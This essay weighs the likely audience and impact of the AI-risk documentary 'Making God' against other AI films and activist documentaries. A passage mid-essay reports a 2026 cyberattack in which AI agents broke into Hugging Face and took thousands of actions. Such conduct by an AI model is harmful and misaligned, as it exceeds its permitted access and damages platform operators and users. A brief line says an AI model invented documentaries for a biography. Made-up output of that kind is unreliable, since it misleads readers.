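Eight million is a plausible figure for a documentary that does well on Netflix. *The Widower*, a crime documentary, opened with 11.6 million views in one week, according to The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026), which reprints Netflix's weekly charts. *Turning Point: Generation 9/11* had 5.9 million views in its second week on the chart. Netflix calculates views by dividing the total hours watched by the running time, so two people who each watch half of a film count as one view.

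### Trazzi's doubts

Michaël Trazzi, who made a documentary about the California AI bill SB-1047 with Narouei's help, doubted that *Making God* had what a Netflix hit needs. He thought a film with the reach of *The Social Dilemma*, which he put at more than 100 million people, would need either very famous participants or exclusive interviews, preferably with whistleblowers from AI companies. He wrote on Manifund that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were no longer really insiders and that Will MacAskill had already given plenty of interviews. He could not see what original story connected them. He also thought some early footage of Axiotes and Narouei at work distracted from the interviews.

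Trazzi was especially unsure about the legal scholar Rose Chan Loui. The filmmakers had credited her three appearances on the *80,000 Hours* podcast with "millions of views", but he found only one or two thousand.

He also thought the film was expensive. In a 2023 survey of 74 British documentary makers, only 13 percent had budgets above £400,000, which put *Making God* in about the top tenth even before Narouei disclosed its full cost. Licensed footage took up 27 percent of the post-production budget, and Trazzi thought a crew could easily film some of it, such as the shots of data centres and political institutions. He knew of a rival AI documentary that might overshadow this one. It involved Tristan Harris, a technology critic who appeared in *The Social Dilemma*.

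Narouei answered the questions about money well. He compared the film with documentaries made for international distribution, which he said commonly cost in the low seven figures, and said the team would license stock footage only where filming was impractical. He and Axiotes would appear on screen only when it added "stakes or clarity". He was vaguer about the interviews, promising more contributors once they were cleared. He named no exclusive insider and did not describe an original story.

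The film has since improved on both counts. Stephen Fry is famous outside AI, and the theme of people power at least connects the interviews. Trazzi himself wanted the film to succeed and said it was worth making.

### *The AI Doc*

The rival film was presumably *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which had nearly everything Trazzi asked for. Its co-director Daniel Roher had won an Oscar for *Navalny*. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all gave interviews. It premiered at Sundance, and Focus Features, a major distributor, released it in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Apple TV's page for the film lists 49 of 57 reviews as positive.

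Very few people went to see the film. It took $646,020 in its opening weekend, or about $820 per cinema, and $1,271,825 in the United States in total, according to The Numbers, a box-office site. At around $12 a ticket, that is roughly 100,000 people. By comparison, *An Inconvenient Truth* took about $22.5 million in American cinemas between June and September 2006.

Cinema audiences are a poor guide to streaming, where Axiotes expects to find most of his viewers. *The AI Doc* reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May, according to When to Stream, and Netflix four months later. In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology, which Harris co-founded, celebrated that hundreds of millions of people could now easily see the film.

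The film then missed Netflix's list of the ten most-watched English-language films in both of its first two weeks. The tenth-placed film had 2.2 million views in the first week and 2.5 million in the second, so *The AI Doc* must have had fewer than 4.7 million in total. Viewing may have been lower because Netflix does not offer the film in every country and anybody keen to see it could have rented it in April. Steady viewing over several months could still add up to a large audience, but this is a discouraging start for a film with better access and a better-known director than *Making God*.

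A month later, a much smaller AI documentary did better. *AI Gone Wild*, an episode of Netflix's quick-turnaround series *Instadocs*, drew 5.1 million views in its first week and came third on the English-language television list, according to The Futon Critic. It reconstructs a July 2026 cyberattack in which agents created by OpenAI researchers broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and took about 17,000 actions there over two days. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo among the interviewees. The *Making God* team had been negotiating to interview him the previous autumn.

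The comparison is a little unfair, because *Instadocs* episodes can be short (an earlier one ran for 29 minutes) and Netflix promotes its own series. Still, people apparently will watch a programme about dangerous AI when it covers a recent event. Netflix released this episode within three months of the attack, whereas *Making God* has been in production since 2024.

A buyer will have several other AI films to compare it with. Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* played at the Tribeca festival in June, and Weitzman (2026), in a review for TheWrap, found it enlightening and anxiety-provoking. Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* premiered at Sundance alongside *The AI Doc* and takes a much more sceptical view of the technology.

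The linguist Emily Bender gave interviews for both Sundance films and regretted one of the interviews. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call *The AI Doc* "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety" and praise *Ghost in the Machine* for its historical research. If *Making God* resembles *The AI Doc*, Axiotes can expect the same attack.

None of these figures shows whether anyone who watched *The AI Doc* did anything about AI afterwards. The Center for Humane Technology offers viewers a discussion guide, a report setting out seven principles, and a movement to join, which is quite a lot to take on after a 104-minute film.

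### What viewers did after *An Inconvenient Truth*

Researchers have studied *An Inconvenient Truth* more closely than most issue documentaries. Nolan (2010), in *“An Inconvenient Truth” Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, surveyed cinema audiences and students. The film increased both groups' knowledge and concern, and made them more willing to cut their emissions. But when Nolan followed up with the students a month later, they had not necessarily acted on that willingness.

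A second study, *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011), examined purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects that reduce emissions. Jacobsen obtained records of 12,902 offsets from Carbonfund, a non-profit seller, and compared postal areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with areas further away. A national trend would affect both groups, so he could treat any extra rise in purchases near the cinemas as the film's effect.

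In June and July 2006, purchases near the cinemas rose by about 50 percent relative to purchases elsewhere. Purchases in the two areas had followed similar trends before the film opened and did so again after it left cinemas, so the result is fairly convincing. At least some viewers spent money they would not otherwise have spent, which also answers the suspicion that such films only please people who already agree with them.

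The 50 percent increase was small in absolute terms. Jacobsen calculated that the film led to 182 extra offsets at Carbonfund, worth $16,150. Scaling up to all sellers, he estimated a reduction equal to the yearly emissions of about 5,500 American homes. The effect had nearly vanished by October, and purchases did not rise again a year later, when the annual offsets ran out. Carbonfund did not send a specific renewal reminder, so some of those buyers may have forgotten to renew.

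The film's larger effect was probably on opinion. Jacobsen cites a Pew poll in which the share of Americans who thought human activity was warming the earth rose from 41 to 50 percent between June and July 2006, though other things could have contributed. But The Conversation describes a separate analysis that linked media mentions of the film to greater public urgency, and found that polarisation fell after its release. A former Democratic vice-president apparently did not drive conservatives away, at least at first. In Jacobsen's estimates, the effect on offsets may even have been stronger in conservative areas, although that difference could be chance.

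Like Axiotes, the makers of *The Age of Stupid*, a British climate film from 2009, wanted to move a mass audience to act. Their aim was "to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists". Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema just before and after they saw the film, then again ten weeks and about fifteen months later. Viewers left the cinema more worried, more motivated and more confident that they could do something. Among the 104 who answered all four surveys, none of these gains measurably lasted. People who keep answering surveys for over a year are probably keener than most, so a typical viewer may have lost interest faster.

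Howell's study gives reason for caution about the surveys Axiotes plans to conduct before and after viewing. A survey at the end of *The Age of Stupid* would have made the film look like a success. Axiotes needs to ask the same people months later what they have done. He also needs a comparison group, because a news story like the Hugging Face attack could change everyone's views between two surveys.

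Jacobsen's method will not help much if a streaming service releases the film everywhere on the same day. The team could instead recruit a few thousand people and show the film early to a randomly chosen half. That would cost a small fraction of what the film cost and be much more informative than a count of press mentions.

### Why *Blackfish* worked

*Blackfish* (2013) is the best example on Axiotes's list of a film that changed something. It is about Tilikum, a captive orca that killed the trainer Dawn Brancheau at SeaWorld in Florida in 2010. After CNN broadcast the film in October 2013, several musicians cancelled performances at SeaWorld's parks. Attendance at the parks fell by about 4 percent in 2014. That August, SeaWorld's share price dropped by a third in a day after the company admitted that publicity about the orcas was hurting business. SeaWorld stopped breeding orcas in March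 2016, and California banned orca breeding and theatrical orca shows later that year.

*Blackfish* was one of several causes. Animal-welfare groups had campaigned against SeaWorld for years, and federal safety regulators had moved to keep trainers away from the animals before the film was made. In 2015 California's coastal regulator made a breeding ban a condition of approving bigger tanks. But the film's share of the credit looks substantial. The legislator who first proposed a California ban cited it, and in 2018 SeaWorld and its former chief executive agreed to pay more than $5 million to settle federal charges that they had misled investors about the film's effect on the business.

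*Blackfish* may not have held its viewers' attention any longer than *An Inconvenient Truth* did, but the breeding ban remained in force after people stopped being angry. Carbon offsets, by contrast, depend on buyers caring again every year. *Blackfish* is the most hopeful precedent for *Making God*, because a brief burst of concern could be enough if campaigners quickly turn it into a law or a company commitment.

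AI companies are much harder to pressure than SeaWorld was. A family can skip a theme park and go to the beach, but someone who uses a chatbot at work every day gives up something useful by boycotting it. A lost subscription also matters less to a company with large business customers. *Blackfish* had an obvious demand, to stop keeping orcas for entertainment, and an animal whose suffering viewers could see. *Making God* has to explain a danger that lies mostly in the future, and its makers have not settled on a demand. The Hugging Face attack makes the danger easier to explain, because AI agents have now done something alarming that a filmmaker can reconstruct.

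SeaWorld had a park in California, which gave the state power over it. Several leading AI companies have their headquarters there, so campaigners could likewise seek state action without waiting for Congress.

*The Social Dilemma* (2020) is closer in subject, and it shows the risk of relying on audience size. If Trazzi's figure is right, it reached four times as many people as in Axiotes's optimistic scenario. Yet the House never voted on a children's online safety bill that the US Senate passed by a huge majority in 2024. Other countries did pass new rules for social media, but leaked company documents and parents' campaigns also pushed governments to act, so it is hard to say how much the film contributed.

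*Seaspiracy* (2021) shows how errors can make a documentary easy to criticise. It claimed that the oceans could be practically empty by 2048, based on a disputed reading of a 2006 study, and several people and organisations in it complained that the filmmakers had taken their words out of context. Many viewers then heard about the errors as well as the fishing industry. Narouei has said that *Making God* will include only claims the team can corroborate. He has good reason to check them, since an AI model invented documentaries for his own biography.

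### Short videos and fiction

A feature film also has to compete with much shorter videos for donors' money. ControlAI has sponsored videos that drew 1.6 million and 1.8 million views, not far below the number *The AI Doc* needed to make Netflix's top ten. Narouei's heavily advertised campaign *Your Identity Isn't Yours*, which led to the 3,000 letters to MPs, drew 32 million views or engagements. These numbers can't be compared directly with a film's audience, because a social media view can last a few seconds.

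The letters are a better basis for comparison. The campaign produced about one letter for every 11,000 views or engagements. At that rate, 8 million viewers of *Making God* would write about 750 letters, and 25 million would write about 2,300. Someone who has watched a whole film should be more likely to write than someone scrolling past a clip, but only if the film asks them to.

Narouei says on Manifund that a commercial with the same 32 million views or engagements, apparently the same production, cost more than £100,000 to make. That is around £33 a letter, though the figure may exclude advertising. To match it, a $1.6 million film would have to produce about 37,000 letters, or one from every 220 viewers in the conservative scenario. Axiotes could fairly object that letters are a narrow measure, and that a film can give people an understanding of AI that a clip can't. Selling the film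 would also recover some of its cost, while money spent on advertising can't be recovered. But if the aim is to get letters to legislators this year, short videos look like the better buy.

One donor on Manifund thought the pair should make fiction instead, because stories move people more than facts do. Fiction can find a bigger audience. *Unabomber*, a drama about Ted Kaczynski, who killed people in a campaign against modern technology, had 41.3 million Netflix views in its first two weeks. *The AI Doc* failed to chart in the first of those weeks. But *Unabomber* starred Russell Crowe, whose films usually cost much more than $1.6 million.

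It is less clear that fiction changes what people do for longer than a documentary does. *The Age of Stupid* mixed documentary footage with a fictional survivor looking back from a ruined 2055, and its effects on viewers' attitudes still faded. A sceptical viewer can also dismiss fiction as invented, which is harder to do with the Hugging Face attack. Axiotes and Narouei may try both forms, since they have said their next project will most likely be a fictional feature.
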